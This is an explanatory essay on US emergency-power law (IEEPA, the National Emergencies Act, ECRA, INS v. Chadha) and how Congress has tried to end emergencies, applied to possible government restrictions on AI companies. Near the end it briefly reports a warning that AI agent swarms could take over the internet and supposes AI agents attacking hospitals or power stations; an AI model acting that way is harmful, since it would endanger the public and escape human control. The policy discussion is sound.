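For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, the legal authority for Lutnick's letter would have come from IEEPA. Congress first gave the president modern export-control powers in 1940 and usually set a date for them to expire. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the system from 1940 to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repeatedly allowed to lapse.

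When the 1979 act lapsed in 1994, Bill Clinton declared an emergency over foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, and used IEEPA to keep the existing rules in force. Congress revived the act in November 2000, but it expired for good the following August. George W. Bush then declared a new emergency, which his successors renewed every year. Both declarations were used to keep a permanent licensing system running because Congress had not renewed the law, not to respond to a sudden crisis.

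ECRA ended that arrangement in 2018, 24 years after Clinton's emergency program began. It has no expiry date, and it added the section on emerging technologies that Lutnick cited in 2026. Congress later passed a law to replace Biden's emergency program on investment in China, about two years after that program began.

An administration that wants to restrict an American AI company quickly can now choose between the two laws.

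| | Emergency order under IEEPA | Letter under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can take effect once the president declares an emergency and signs the order | Can take effect when the company receives it |
| Foreign link | A threat substantially from abroad and a foreign interest in the property | An export, a transfer abroad or a release to a foreign person |
| Publicity | President publishes the order and reports to Congress | Private unless someone discloses it |
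| Court review | Ordinary review of what agencies do under the order, plus constitutional claims | No ordinary review; constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded the law |
| Congress | Yearly renewal by the president and regular reports | No renewal; reports every 180 days on emerging-technology controls |

On most of these points the letter suits the government better. The public learned of Lutnick's first letter because Anthropic announced it, and could read the wording four days later, when Bloomberg obtained a copy. A smaller company that feared angering its regulator might have kept quiet. Just Security warns that one-off private directives leave the industry and the public unaware of the threat the government thinks it is addressing.

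Court review also differs greatly. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. That act lets a judge strike down a decision that is lawful in principle but badly reasoned. Judge Nichols used it against the TikTok restrictions in 2020, when he faulted Commerce for ignoring obvious alternatives. Anthropic could have made the same complaint about a worldwide ban, but under ECRA a court would probably have refused to hear it as an Administrative Procedure Act claim. The company would have had to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and judges rarely accept the first kind of claim.

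Unlike ECRA, IEEPA can block payments, loans and share purchases that involve no export. Neither law clearly lets the government stop Americans from training a model in America, but ECRA gives it more power over foreign researchers in American laboratories. A Canadian engineer's work probably does not make a model foreign property under IEEPA, but giving that engineer the weights may be a controlled export under ECRA's deemed-export rule. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for these controls. Commerce could therefore require a license before a laboratory lets foreign staff handle an unfinished model. The Americans on the team could keep working, but a laboratory that depends heavily on foreign researchers might have to pause the training run.

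## How was Congress meant to end an emergency, and what did the 1983 ruling change?

Under the original 1976 NEA, a simple majority in each chamber could end an emergency, and the president could not veto the decision. Congress lost that power through *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a Supreme Court ruling in a deportation case. Congress can still vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the measure, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

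### The bargain of 1976

The senators who drafted the NEA first proposed that an emergency would lapse after six months unless Congress voted to continue it until a set date. The executive branch objected, as Weitzman recounts in *Back to Good*, a study of the act's history. The drafters then reversed the rule, so that an emergency would continue until Congress or the president ended it. They also exempted a growing list of statutes and gave officials two years, instead of nine months, to stop relying on the old emergencies.

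In exchange, the executive branch accepted that Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and which never goes to the president. This was a form of legislative veto, which lets one or both chambers cancel an executive action without the president's signature. Officials insisted that all legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, and Antonin Scalia, then a Justice Department lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, said so during a House subcommittee's hearings on the bill. President Gerald Ford signed the bill despite this objection.

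The veto also helps explain why Congress left "national emergency" undefined. Congress did not need a definition if it could review each declaration afterward and cancel the ones it disagreed with. A year later, it put the same veto into IEEPA.

### Jagdish Chadha's deportation

Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya, came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he was of good character, had lived in the country for at least seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. Immigration law required the attorney general to report such suspensions to Congress, and either chamber could cancel one by passing a resolution.

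The House canceled the suspension of Chadha's deportation on December 16, 1975, three days before the deadline for doing so. A committee had reviewed 340 cases and decided that six people, including Chadha, did not meet the hardship test. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, and the House passed it without debate or a recorded vote. Neither the Senate nor the president took part.

Chadha challenged the veto in court. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the agency trying to deport him, agreed that the veto was unconstitutional, so the House and Senate defended it themselves. Chadha won in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two.

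Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress can make law only by passing a measure in both chambers (bicameral passage) and then sending it to the president to sign or veto (presentment). James Madison had worried that Congress would get around the president by calling a bill a "resolution", so the Constitution requires presentment for every order, resolution or vote that needs both chambers, except one to adjourn.

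The House's vote counted as lawmaking because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, obliging the attorney general to deport a man who would otherwise have stayed. Without the veto clause, Congress could have done that only by passing a law. Burger accepted that the veto was convenient but said that the framers had valued other things above efficiency. Congress had given the attorney general the decision, so it had to accept his choices until it changed the law.

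The Court struck down only the veto. The attorney general kept his power to suspend deportations, because the immigration act provided that if one part was invalid, the rest would stand.

### Why the ruling covered emergencies

The NEA's veto came closer to meeting the Constitution's requirements, since both chambers had to vote. But it bypassed the president, and ending an emergency changes people's legal rights. For example, a company barred from buying foreign equipment under an emergency order can buy it again once the emergency ends.

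Justice Lewis Powell would have ruled for Chadha on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court by judging six individuals. That reasoning would probably not have affected the NEA. He noted that Burger's reasoning would apparently invalidate every legislative veto. Theodore Olson, who helped prepare the Reagan administration's argument, recounts that the Court removed most of the remaining doubt two weeks later by rejecting vetoes in two more cases. In one case, the veto applied to Federal Trade Commission rules and, like the NEA's, required a vote of both chambers.

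Justice Byron White, dissenting, wrote that the decision would invalidate nearly 200 statutory provisions, and his appendix lists the NEA and IEEPA among the laws affected. He argued that a legislative veto makes no new law and only stops officials from using a power that Congress gave them subject to that veto. Presidents had often accepted this condition in exchange for broader authority. Without the veto, he argued, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed statutes or hand over power it could not supervise. His argument fits emergency powers well, because nobody can list every emergency in advance.

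But White's own theory fits the NEA less well. He treated the attorney general's decision as a proposal that both chambers accept by staying silent, so an objection from either defeats it. He conceded that a veto requiring both chambers might be different. Under the NEA, an emergency took effect immediately and could continue even if one chamber voted against it.

Weitzman argues that the Court could still uphold the NEA's original veto under a narrower reading of *Chadha*, one that treats the veto as a political check on the president rather than as interference in ordinary regulation. He concedes that the Court would probably reject this reading.

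### From concurrent to joint resolution

For two years after *Chadha*, courts would probably not have enforced the method that the National Emergencies Act gave Congress for ending an emergency. Some lawyers feared that a court might strike down the whole act, on the theory that Congress would not have passed it without the legislative veto. A group of merchants made that argument in a lawsuit.

In 1985, Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the Senate committee behind the NEA, proposed fixing the law by replacing "concurrent resolution" with "joint resolution", so that the president could veto a decision to end an emergency. The Senate added his amendment to a foreign relations bill by voice vote, and Ronald Reagan signed the bill on August 16. An appeals court then treated the merchants' argument as moot.

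The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) quotes Mathias's explanation to the Senate. He said that if Congress wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, they would reach the same impasse whether Congress used a concurrent or a joint resolution. Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber or would have to use its control over spending. This was accurate after *Chadha* made concurrent resolutions useless for ending an emergency. Under the original 1976 act, though, a concurrent resolution would have ended the emergency even if the president disagreed.

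The table shows the votes needed if every member votes.

| | 1976 rule | Current rule, after a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives needed to end an emergency | 218 of 435 | 290 of 435 |
| Senators needed to end an emergency | 51 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Representatives who can keep it alive | 218 | 146 |
| Senators who can keep it alive | 50, if the vice president does not break the tie against them | 34 |

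The president needs enough support in only one chamber to sustain a veto, so 34 senators can keep an emergency in force even if the other 501 members of Congress vote to end it. The override vote starts in the chamber that first passed the resolution, and if it fails there, the other chamber never votes on the override.

Even under the 1976 rule, a president whose party controlled either chamber could usually have kept an emergency going. *Chadha* mattered most for presidents whose opponents controlled both chambers, or who faced a revolt by a few members of their own party.

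### The procedure that remains

Section 1622 of the U.S. Code still sets a fast timetable for a resolution to end an emergency, which a member of either chamber can introduce. A committee has 15 calendar days to report the resolution to the full chamber, which must vote within the next three days. The other chamber then follows the same timetable. If both use all their time and pass identical texts, the resolution is ready for the president about 36 days after its introduction. If the texts differ, negotiators from the two chambers have six days to agree on one, and the chambers have six more to vote on it.

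The timetable matters most in the Senate, where it normally takes 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Because there is a deadline for a vote, opponents of a termination resolution cannot block it by prolonging debate, and 51 senators can pass it.

Congress must also revisit each emergency every six months, when each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end it. Romano Mazzoli, a Democratic representative from Kentucky, told the House in 1975 that this would force members to confront emergencies regularly. But the chambers are required only to consider a vote, not to hold one, and Congress has treated even that duty as optional. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, under Frank Church, the NEA committee's other co-chairman. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such review until 2005.

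The deadlines have no penalty or other means of enforcement, and a chamber that wants to avoid a vote has several ways to do so:

- **Leaving the resolution in a House committee.** A Senate committee automatically loses control of a resolution after 15 days. In the House, a member must move to take it away from the committee, and the House has set such a motion aside before.
- **Changing the timetable.** The NEA lets either chamber vote to depart from the deadlines, and the Constitution lets each set its own rules. In its rules manual, the House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Act* lists orders from 2019, 2021 and 2023 that altered the procedure for particular emergencies.
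- **Amending the text.** If one chamber passes a different version and the two trade amendments instead of appointing negotiators, no deadline applies, and either can let the resolution die.

The Senate also appears to allow only one fast-track vote on each emergency in a six-month period. The NEA has no special timetable for overriding a veto.

If the president's allies hold a majority in the House, they can therefore suspend the timetable and never vote on the emergency, so he does not have to use his veto.

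### What ending an emergency leaves in place

When an emergency ends, officials must stop using the powers that depended on it. Under the NEA, however, unfinished legal proceedings continue, the government can bring new ones over earlier conduct, and people still owe any duties and penalties that had already come due. Suppose a company installs banned Chinese software in March and Congress ends the emergency in June. The government could still fine the company in September for the March violation, even though other companies could by then install the software legally.

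The government might try to keep a ban in force by calling it an "action taken" before the emergency ended, since the NEA also protects such actions. That reading would make termination almost pointless and leave little purpose for section 1706, the U.S. Code's *Savings provisions* for IEEPA, which lets the president keep some restrictions after an emergency ends.

Under section 1706, the president may continue an existing prohibition on dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, if he decides that claims involving that country or its nationals make this necessary. For example, if the Treasury had frozen $50 million belonging to a Chinese AI company that owed money to Americans, he could probably keep it frozen until they settled their claims. He would have trouble using the same section to prolong a ban on downloading the company's models, because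 the ban would not help pay those claims.

Congress can cancel these leftover freezes when it ends the emergency. Section 1706 still specifies a concurrent resolution for this, because the 1985 amendment did not change that section. A joint resolution would presumably work, since it is a law. Section 1706 also required the president to report on continued freezes every six months, but another law ended that duty in 2000.

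Ending an emergency does not affect measures with a separate legal basis, such as export controls or the COINS Act's limits on investment. It can also undo more than Congress wants. If a president restricts AI through an additional-steps order under the 2015 hacking emergency, a resolution ending that emergency would also end the sanctions on foreign hackers. Congress could instead pass a law canceling only the AI order, but it probably could not use the NEA's timetable to do so.

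### Did Congress agree to this?

Critics of the present system say that *Chadha* destroyed the basis on which Congress gave presidents these powers. Dayton (2023) told a House subcommittee in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* that the decision turned the delegation into "something far broader than intended". The history supports this view. The drafters gave up their six-month limit and accepted a termination vote in its place. The Court then made that vote subject to the president's veto, so Congress lost the most important thing it had received for its 1976 concessions, which the president kept.

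Congress chose to keep the law after *Chadha*. It could have repealed the NEA, narrowed the powers, or returned to the drafters' first plan, under which emergencies lapsed unless Congress renewed them. Instead it changed "concurrent" to "joint" in a voice vote on an unrelated bill. It has since strengthened IEEPA by adding the power to confiscate property and raising the penalties. Burger also noted in his opinion that Congress can always change what it has delegated by passing another law.

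But a law to repeal or narrow the powers needs the president's signature or two-thirds majorities to override a veto, just as ending an emergency does. In the 2026 tariff case, Justice Gorsuch warned that a power given to the president "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", because presidents have good reason to veto any attempt (quoted in Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, 2026). Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, finds this a compelling reason for judges to be wary of reading statutes as broad grants of power.

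An article in Lawfare answers that Congress has other tools for resisting a president who threatens a veto. Gorsuch mentioned one, its control over spending. Dayton gives the example of the Pentagon, which needs a new budget every year and so still asks Congress before moving certain funds, although it does not think the law requires this. Congress would find it harder to use its control over spending against an IEEPA order, since a ban on private transactions costs the government little. It could add a clause to a large spending bill forbidding officials to spend anything on enforcing the order, and the president would have to sign or veto the bill as a whole. This could work only if majorities in both chambers were willing to risk a government shutdown over it.

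## What has happened when Congress tried to end an emergency?

Congress has ended one national emergency since it passed the NEA in 1976, and Joe Biden had already announced that he would end that one himself. It voted twice in 2019 to end Donald Trump's border emergency but could not override his vetoes. In 2025 and 2026 each chamber voted to end his emergency over Canada, but they never passed the same resolution, and the Supreme Court struck down the related tariffs first. No member of Congress appears to have tried to end the emergencies behind the AI measures.

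### How many emergencies there are

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Trump declared another in August, over the electricity grid, so the total is at least 92. He has declared about 25 of them in not quite six years in office. George W. Bush declared 14 and Barack Obama 12, each in eight years, according to WBHM.

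More than half of declared national emergencies are still in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48 in early 2026. The total is probably slightly higher, because Casey and colleagues counted 46 under IEEPA alone in a September 2025 update of their report, and a few others, such as the one over the September 11 attacks, rest on different laws. The oldest still in force, over Iran, dates from November 14, 1979.

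When emergencies end, it is nearly always because a president revokes or does not renew them. Even the renewal deadline is less strict than it looks. Obama renewed a 1995 emergency over Iran's oil industry early, in January 2017. Trump next renewed it in March 2018, although the Brennan Center notes that it had technically lapsed two months earlier.

The Congressional Research Service counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency up to February 2025. Thirteen received floor action in at least one chamber, and one became law. Members have since brought at least eight more to some kind of vote, but none has become law.

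Congress has also almost entirely ignored its duty to revisit every emergency every six months. With 48 emergencies now in force, each chamber would have to consider 96 votes a year to do so.

### Katrina and the border wall

The first termination resolution came in 2005, almost three decades after the NEA. After Hurricane Katrina, Bush declared an emergency that let federal contractors in the damaged areas pay less than the usual local wage. On October 20, George Miller, a Democratic representative from California, introduced a resolution to end it. Bush revoked the declaration on November 3, the day before the committee's 15 days ran out, and Miller let the House set his resolution aside.

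Bush may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that he wanted to spare his party a recorded vote on wages. If so, the procedure achieved its purpose without a vote.

On February 15, 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency on February 26, and the Senate agreed 59–41 on March 14, with 12 Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248–181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds majority needed.

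Senators tried again six months later. The resolution passed the Senate 54–41 and the House 236–174. Trump vetoed it on October 15, and the Senate's override vote, 53–36, fell seven votes short. The emergency lasted until Biden ended it in January 2021.

### The one that Congress ended

Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency in March 2020, and Biden kept renewing it. In May 2021 Paul Gosar, a Republican representative from Arizona, introduced a resolution to end it. Democrats controlled the House and did not want to vote on the resolution, so in June they passed a rule exempting it from the NEA's deadlines. Gosar introduced an identical one two days later. The House then exempted every resolution on the COVID-19 emergency from the deadlines.

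The Senate had no such rule. In March 2022, it passed a resolution from Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, by 48–47, helped by absences. It passed another of his in November by 62–36. The House did not vote on either resolution.

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. Gosar reintroduced his resolution on January 9, and the House passed it on February 1 by 229–197. The Senate passed it on March 29 by 68–23, and Biden signed it on April 10.

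Biden had opposed the resolution and gave no reason when he signed it. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, treats it as a sign that Congress had become eager to rein in presidents. That seems too hopeful. In January the White House had warned that an abrupt end would cause chaos in the health system, but in the same statement it promised to end the emergency on May 11. When Biden signed the resolution, he ended the emergency only a month earlier than planned. A separate public health emergency, on which many of the medical rules depended, continued until May 11.

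The votes didn't force Biden to sign either. The Senate had passed the resolution by more than two-thirds, but the House's 229 votes were 55 short of the number needed to override a veto. Some House Democrats might have switched sides by April, when the emergency was nearly over. Still, the most likely explanation is that Biden saw little point in vetoing a resolution to end an emergency he was about to end himself.

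### Five sanctions emergencies in one day

Members of Congress first tried to end an emergency under IEEPA in the summer of 2023, when House members introduced five resolutions to end the emergencies over the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. Bush and Obama had declared these emergencies, and their successors had renewed them. The House debated each resolution for 30 minutes and voted on all five on July 18.

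None came close. The Libya resolution did best in absolute terms, with 30 votes for and 388 against. The one on Iraq got 26.

Two years later Trump ended the Syria emergency on his own, by executive order. The House had voted 394–29 to keep it.

### The tariff emergencies

Trump's tariffs produced the largest group of termination votes so far. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, led most of the Senate attempts, and Gregory Meeks, a Democratic representative from New York, led those in the House.

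| Emergency | Chamber and date | Vote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Senate, April 2025 | 51–48 to end it | The House did not vote |
| Brazil | House, September 15, 2025 | 200–198 against forcing a vote | The resolution stayed in committee |
| Brazil | Senate, October 28, 2025 | 52–48 to end it | The House did not vote |
| Canada | Senate, October 29, 2025 | 50–46 to end it | The House did not vote |
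| Worldwide trade | Senate, October 30, 2025 | 51–47 to end it | The House did not vote |
| Canada | House, February 11, 2026 | 219–211 to end it | The Senate does not appear to have voted |

The Senate also rejected two resolutions in 2025. A resolution to end Trump's energy emergency lost 52–47 in February, and an earlier attempt to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs failed on a 49–49 tie in April.

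Republican senators Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Mitch McConnell and Rand Paul provided the deciding votes for the Canada resolutions in both April and October. MS NOW's *Snubbing Trump, bipartisan group of senators votes against Canada tariffs* predicted in April that the House would ignore the result, and it did.

Kaine knew the resolutions would not become law. He expected rising prices to make it "untenable" for Republicans to keep supporting the tariffs, according to Castanet's *Senate vote on nullifying tariffs on Canada demonstrates opposition*, an Associated Press story. McConnell's complaints were about Kentucky's farms and bourbon. Mike Crapo of Idaho, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, urged Congress to stay out of the way while Trump negotiated. Sakshi Post's *US Senate moves to block Trump’s global tariffs in rare bipartisan rebuke* quotes him as saying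 that the negotiations were "bearing fruit". That is a real argument for leaving an emergency in place, because a president has less leverage if the other government thinks Congress is about to take away his tariffs. But the same argument could be used to keep an emergency in place indefinitely, since there is nearly always another negotiation.

#### How the House stopped the clock

In March 2025 the Republican majority passed a rule that no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a "calendar day" for resolutions against the February tariff emergencies. This kept the committee's 15 days from running out, so no member could force a vote. Meeks had introduced his Canada resolution on March 6, and it stayed in the Foreign Affairs Committee for 11 months.

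The leaders put the clause into the rule for debating a government funding bill instead of holding a separate vote on it, so a Republican who wanted a vote on tariffs would have had to hold up the funding bill. A later rule included a similar clause for the worldwide tariffs.

The freeze apparently did not yet cover Trump's emergency over Brazil, which he declared on July 30, 2025. Meeks introduced a resolution to end it on August 29, and 17 days later he moved to force the resolution out of committee. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, moved to set that motion aside and, according to Congress.wiki, won by two votes.

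The House rule, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as barring debate until the Supreme Court had ruled on the tariffs, ended before the ruling. In February 2026 the leaders asked the House to extend it, but a few Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension. Meeks got his vote on Canada the next day.

Six Republicans voted with him, and Jared Golden of Maine was the only Democrat to vote no. Moments before the vote closed, Trump threatened Republicans who opposed his tariffs, as Desrochers and Hill (2026) reported in Politico.

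#### Two votes that did not add up

By then both chambers had voted to end the same emergency, the Senate twice. But Trump received nothing to sign or veto, because the House had passed its own resolution instead of one of the Senate's. If the House had passed the Senate's October resolution unchanged, it would have gone straight to him. The Senate still had to take up the House's version, as The Washington Times (2026) pointed out.

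That version went to the Senate Finance Committee. It was still there in April, according to The Lobby News' *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, and there is no sign of a vote since. The most likely reason is that the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on February 20, before the committee's 15 days were up, which left senators with little to gain from voting.

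Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs that day but kept the emergency over worldwide trade, and he renewed it in March. He has rebuilt much of the tariff system under other laws. In July he imposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent, with some exemptions, on goods from 60 trading partners that supply more than 99 percent of American imports, according to WKYU's *A defiant Trump imposes replacement tariffs on biggest U.S. trading partners* (2026). He imposed them under a law about unfair trade practices, so ending the emergency would not remove them.

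### Why Congress so rarely succeeds

The usual explanation for why Congress fails to end emergencies is the veto that presidents gained through *Chadha*. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government accountability group POGO, gives the border emergency as its example. The veto fully explains why that emergency continued after majorities in both chambers twice voted to end it.

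The veto explains less about the other resolutions. The two COVID-19 resolutions of 2022 and all the tariff resolutions stopped before they reached a president, and none of the five sanctions resolutions won the support of even a tenth of the House. The veto probably matters indirectly, since members who expect one may decide that a vote isn't worth a fight with their own president. An expected veto can also encourage members to vote against an emergency, since a Republican can please voters at home by opposing a tariff, knowing that the tariff will survive.

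The War Powers Resolution of 1973, on which Congress modeled the NEA's procedure, gives some idea of how members vote when a measure does not go to the president. Under that law, a concurrent resolution is supposed to be enough to end American involvement in hostilities. The Senate adopted a resolution against the Iran war in June 2026, but in November it rejected another by 51–48. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reported that Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported an earlier effort, voted no because the measure would not go to Trump, which made it "just a statement from Congress". Presidents of both parties consider such resolutions unconstitutional. Formally removing the veto therefore does not help much if the president can ignore the result.

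#### Party loyalty and the floor calendar

Party loyalty partly explains why votes to end an emergency fall so far short of two-thirds. Only six House Republicans and four Senate Republicans voted against Trump on the Canada emergency. The House vote to end it got 219 votes, 68 short of the number needed to override a veto. Still, the Senate has voted to end an emergency at least nine times since 2019, and the president's own party controlled the Senate each time.

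The House, by contrast, has passed four termination resolutions. Three passed when the president's opponents controlled the House, and the exception was the February 2026 resolution on Canada.

Control of the floor schedule explains most of this difference. In the Senate, the NEA's deadlines bring the resolution to the floor, where a few members of the president's party can join the opposition to pass it. In the House, the majority can prevent that vote by suspending the deadlines. The COVID-19 emergency offers something close to an experiment, because Gosar introduced the same text in 2021 and 2023. It got no vote under Democratic leaders, but the House passed it in 23 days under Republican leaders.

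The two causes are hard to separate completely, because leaders can stop the clock only if most of the House votes for the rule. But a procedural vote is easier for a nervous member to defend, since voting for a rule on a funding bill draws less attention than voting for higher prices on Canadian goods. When a few Republicans stopped supporting these rules in 2026, the House passed the resolution on Canada within a day.

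The frozen calendar probably did not save any of the tariff emergencies. If the House had voted in April 2025 and agreed with the Senate, Trump would almost certainly have vetoed the resolution, and neither chamber was close to having the votes to override him. The freeze did spare him the veto, and it spared House Republicans a choice between him and their constituents. That has some value to a president, as Bush's retreat in 2005 suggests.

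#### Agreement and indifference

In July 2023, the House voted on whether to end five national emergencies that President Biden had renewed. Republicans controlled the House and its leaders allowed the votes, but most Republicans voted to keep all five. The veto, party loyalty and leaders' control of the calendar don't explain those votes.

The best explanation is that members supported the sanctions. Ending an emergency would have lifted restrictions on people whom the Treasury had blocked for their part in wars and repression, and few members wanted to defend that. Casey and colleagues also note that Congress itself has often told presidents to use IEEPA for sanctions. Some scholars they cite go further and describe the law as a quick way for presidents to carry out what Congress wants. This explanation fits most sanctions reasonably well, but not the border wall or the tariffs, for which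 Trump used emergency powers despite opposition from majorities in one or both chambers.

Members of Congress who support an emergency and members who have no interest in it both stay silent, so outsiders can't tell them apart. Few voters follow the emergency over the Congo, and a member gains almost nothing by spending time on it. Of the 13 resolutions that got floor action up to early 2025, eight concerned Katrina, the border or COVID-19, all subjects that had been in the news for weeks or months. Low public interest therefore explains quite well why members never challenge most emergencies. It explains little about what happens to the challenges they do make, since the border emergency was as prominent as any and still survived two votes.

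### Has anyone tried to end the emergencies behind the AI measures?

Congress has apparently not tried to end the 2015 hacking emergency behind the cloud proposal, the 2019 emergency over foreign technology, or the 2023 emergency behind the investment limits. The five resolutions of July 2023, which targeted other emergencies, were the only ones against IEEPA emergencies up to February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The later attempts that reached a vote concerned tariffs and energy.

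Congress's silence on the investment limits mostly reflects agreement. Members later wrote stricter limits into the COINS Act, and a majority that wanted more limits had no reason to end the emergency supporting the existing ones.

The cloud proposal is a less clear case. It never became a final rule, so no company had to obey it or had much reason to ask Congress for help. Industry groups that disliked it complained to the Commerce Department, which could change the details. A termination resolution would also have ended the sanctions on foreign hackers, all to block a reporting duty that might never take effect.

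Congress's inaction is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a president used an emergency to restrict AI in a way that many members opposed. No president has done this yet. The tariff votes are a better guide than the AI measures because they involved large costs for American businesses, a president determined to keep his policy, and members of his own party who disagreed with him.

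## What would this imbalance mean for an AI emergency, and how could it be changed?

A president can declare a national emergency with one signature. Ending it against his wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress, or a court willing to strike down what he does under it. On AI, this imbalance favors whatever the president wants, whether that is more restriction, less restriction or faster development.

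### If a president restricts AI and Congress objects

Suppose a president declares an emergency over AI on March 1 and bars American laboratories from selling foreigners access to their most capable models. The order regulates dealings with foreigners, so it probably has a sound basis in IEEPA. Sixty percent of the members of each chamber object because they expect those customers to switch to Chinese models.

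If both chambers use all their time under the NEA's timetable, a resolution ending the emergency reaches the president around April 6. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto it. If he does, the 261 representatives who supported it are 29 votes short of an override and the 60 senators are seven short, so the ban stays in force. The next year he can extend the emergency by issuing a brief notice.

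The laboratories could sue, but a judge would decide only whether the ban is lawful, not whether it is wise.

### If Congress wants restrictions and the president refuses

This is closer to the situation at the end of 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked developers to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but Donald Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as calling the fears "a hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", referring to the race with China.

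Congress can't make a president declare an emergency. It can pass a law, such as the ban on superintelligence that Sanders wants, but that is harder than passing a resolution to end an emergency. The NEA's fast timetable doesn't apply to an ordinary bill, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and 67 to override a veto. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 will choose which bills get votes and which executives must testify, as Gioino notes, but they can't override a veto without many Republican votes.

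With the support of 34 senators, a president can therefore keep a restriction that most of Congress opposes, or block one that most of Congress wants. The first power comes from how Congress wrote and amended the emergency laws, but the second is the ordinary constitutional veto, which reforming those laws would not change.

Trump opposes slowing the AI industry as a whole, but his officials will act against a particular model that worries them. Three months before he rejected a slowdown, his administration forced two Anthropic models off the market. The Straits Times expects wider rules only after a serious incident, such as an AI attack on critical infrastructure.

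### If a president uses an emergency to speed AI up

Trump declared an energy emergency on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. His order, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), warns of rising demand for energy to power "the next generation of technology" but doesn't mention AI or data centers. It told agencies to use any emergency authority they had to speed up energy projects, including quicker procedures for wetlands and endangered species. It made available the military construction power that Trump had used for the border wall, but did not rely on IEEPA.

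The order gave data centers no exemption or permit of their own. They could benefit only through their electricity supply, and only from some sources. The order's definition of energy includes gas, coal, uranium and hydropower but leaves out wind and solar, so a gas plant that served a data center could get faster treatment but a solar farm could not.

The energy emergency's clearest practical effect was on old power plants. In April 2025 Trump signed a second order to address it, telling the Energy Department to keep important plants running. The department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order a plant to operate during an electricity emergency. From 1977 to 2024 it issued 21 such orders, each over a short crisis such as a hurricane or heat wave. It has issued 61 in the last two years, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*.

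One of these orders kept open the 1,560-megawatt J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which its owner had planned to close on May 31, 2025. Defending the order in court a year later, a government lawyer cited the electricity that planned data centers would need. Utility Dive reported that he also said the energy secretary has "sole discretion" to decide how much risk to the grid is too much. Judge Cornelia Pillard wondered what would stop an eager secretary from intervening anywhere in the country.

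On September 11, 2026, she and two colleagues ruled unanimously that there had been no emergency within the meaning of the act. They called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). The department renewed the order in November anyway. Boston 25 News' *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* reports that, according to environmental groups, the order costs families in the Midwest more than $600,000 extra a day. On December 4 the court refused to reconsider its decision (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). There seems to be no public estimate of how many data centers the plant's power has made possible.

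Courts usually avoid deciding whether an emergency exists. The judges could decide it here because the Federal Power Act lists what counts as one, such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of generating capacity. The NEA has no such list, and Trump's declaration still stands. Several states have challenged it directly, and in October 2026 the judge was still considering whether to dismiss their case. Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* quotes him on the difficulty of reviewing one directive that "sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions".

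Congress has not ended the emergency either. The Senate rejected a second attempt by 51–47 in October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *GOP Senators Halt Effort to End Trump's Energy Emergency Order*, 2025). Trump did give reasons for renewing the emergency in his January 2026 Federal Register notice, mostly complaints about state policies, and warned of "stalling technological innovation". If the new Congress voted to end the emergency, he could veto the resolution. Ending it would not close the coal plants, because the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary act without a presidential declaration.

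### Arguments for an AI emergency

The main attraction of emergency powers is speed. AI agents could attack hospitals or power stations within hours, and an IEEPA order can take effect on the day the president signs it. Canaparo and Larkin reply that Congress can be quick too. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force against al-Qaeda within days of September 11. But in both cases the country had just been attacked and hardly anyone in Congress disagreed about the response. Members disagree about AI, and in an AI emergency many would still be arguing about what had happened. Even so, the need for speed only justifies letting a president act alone at first, not a year later.

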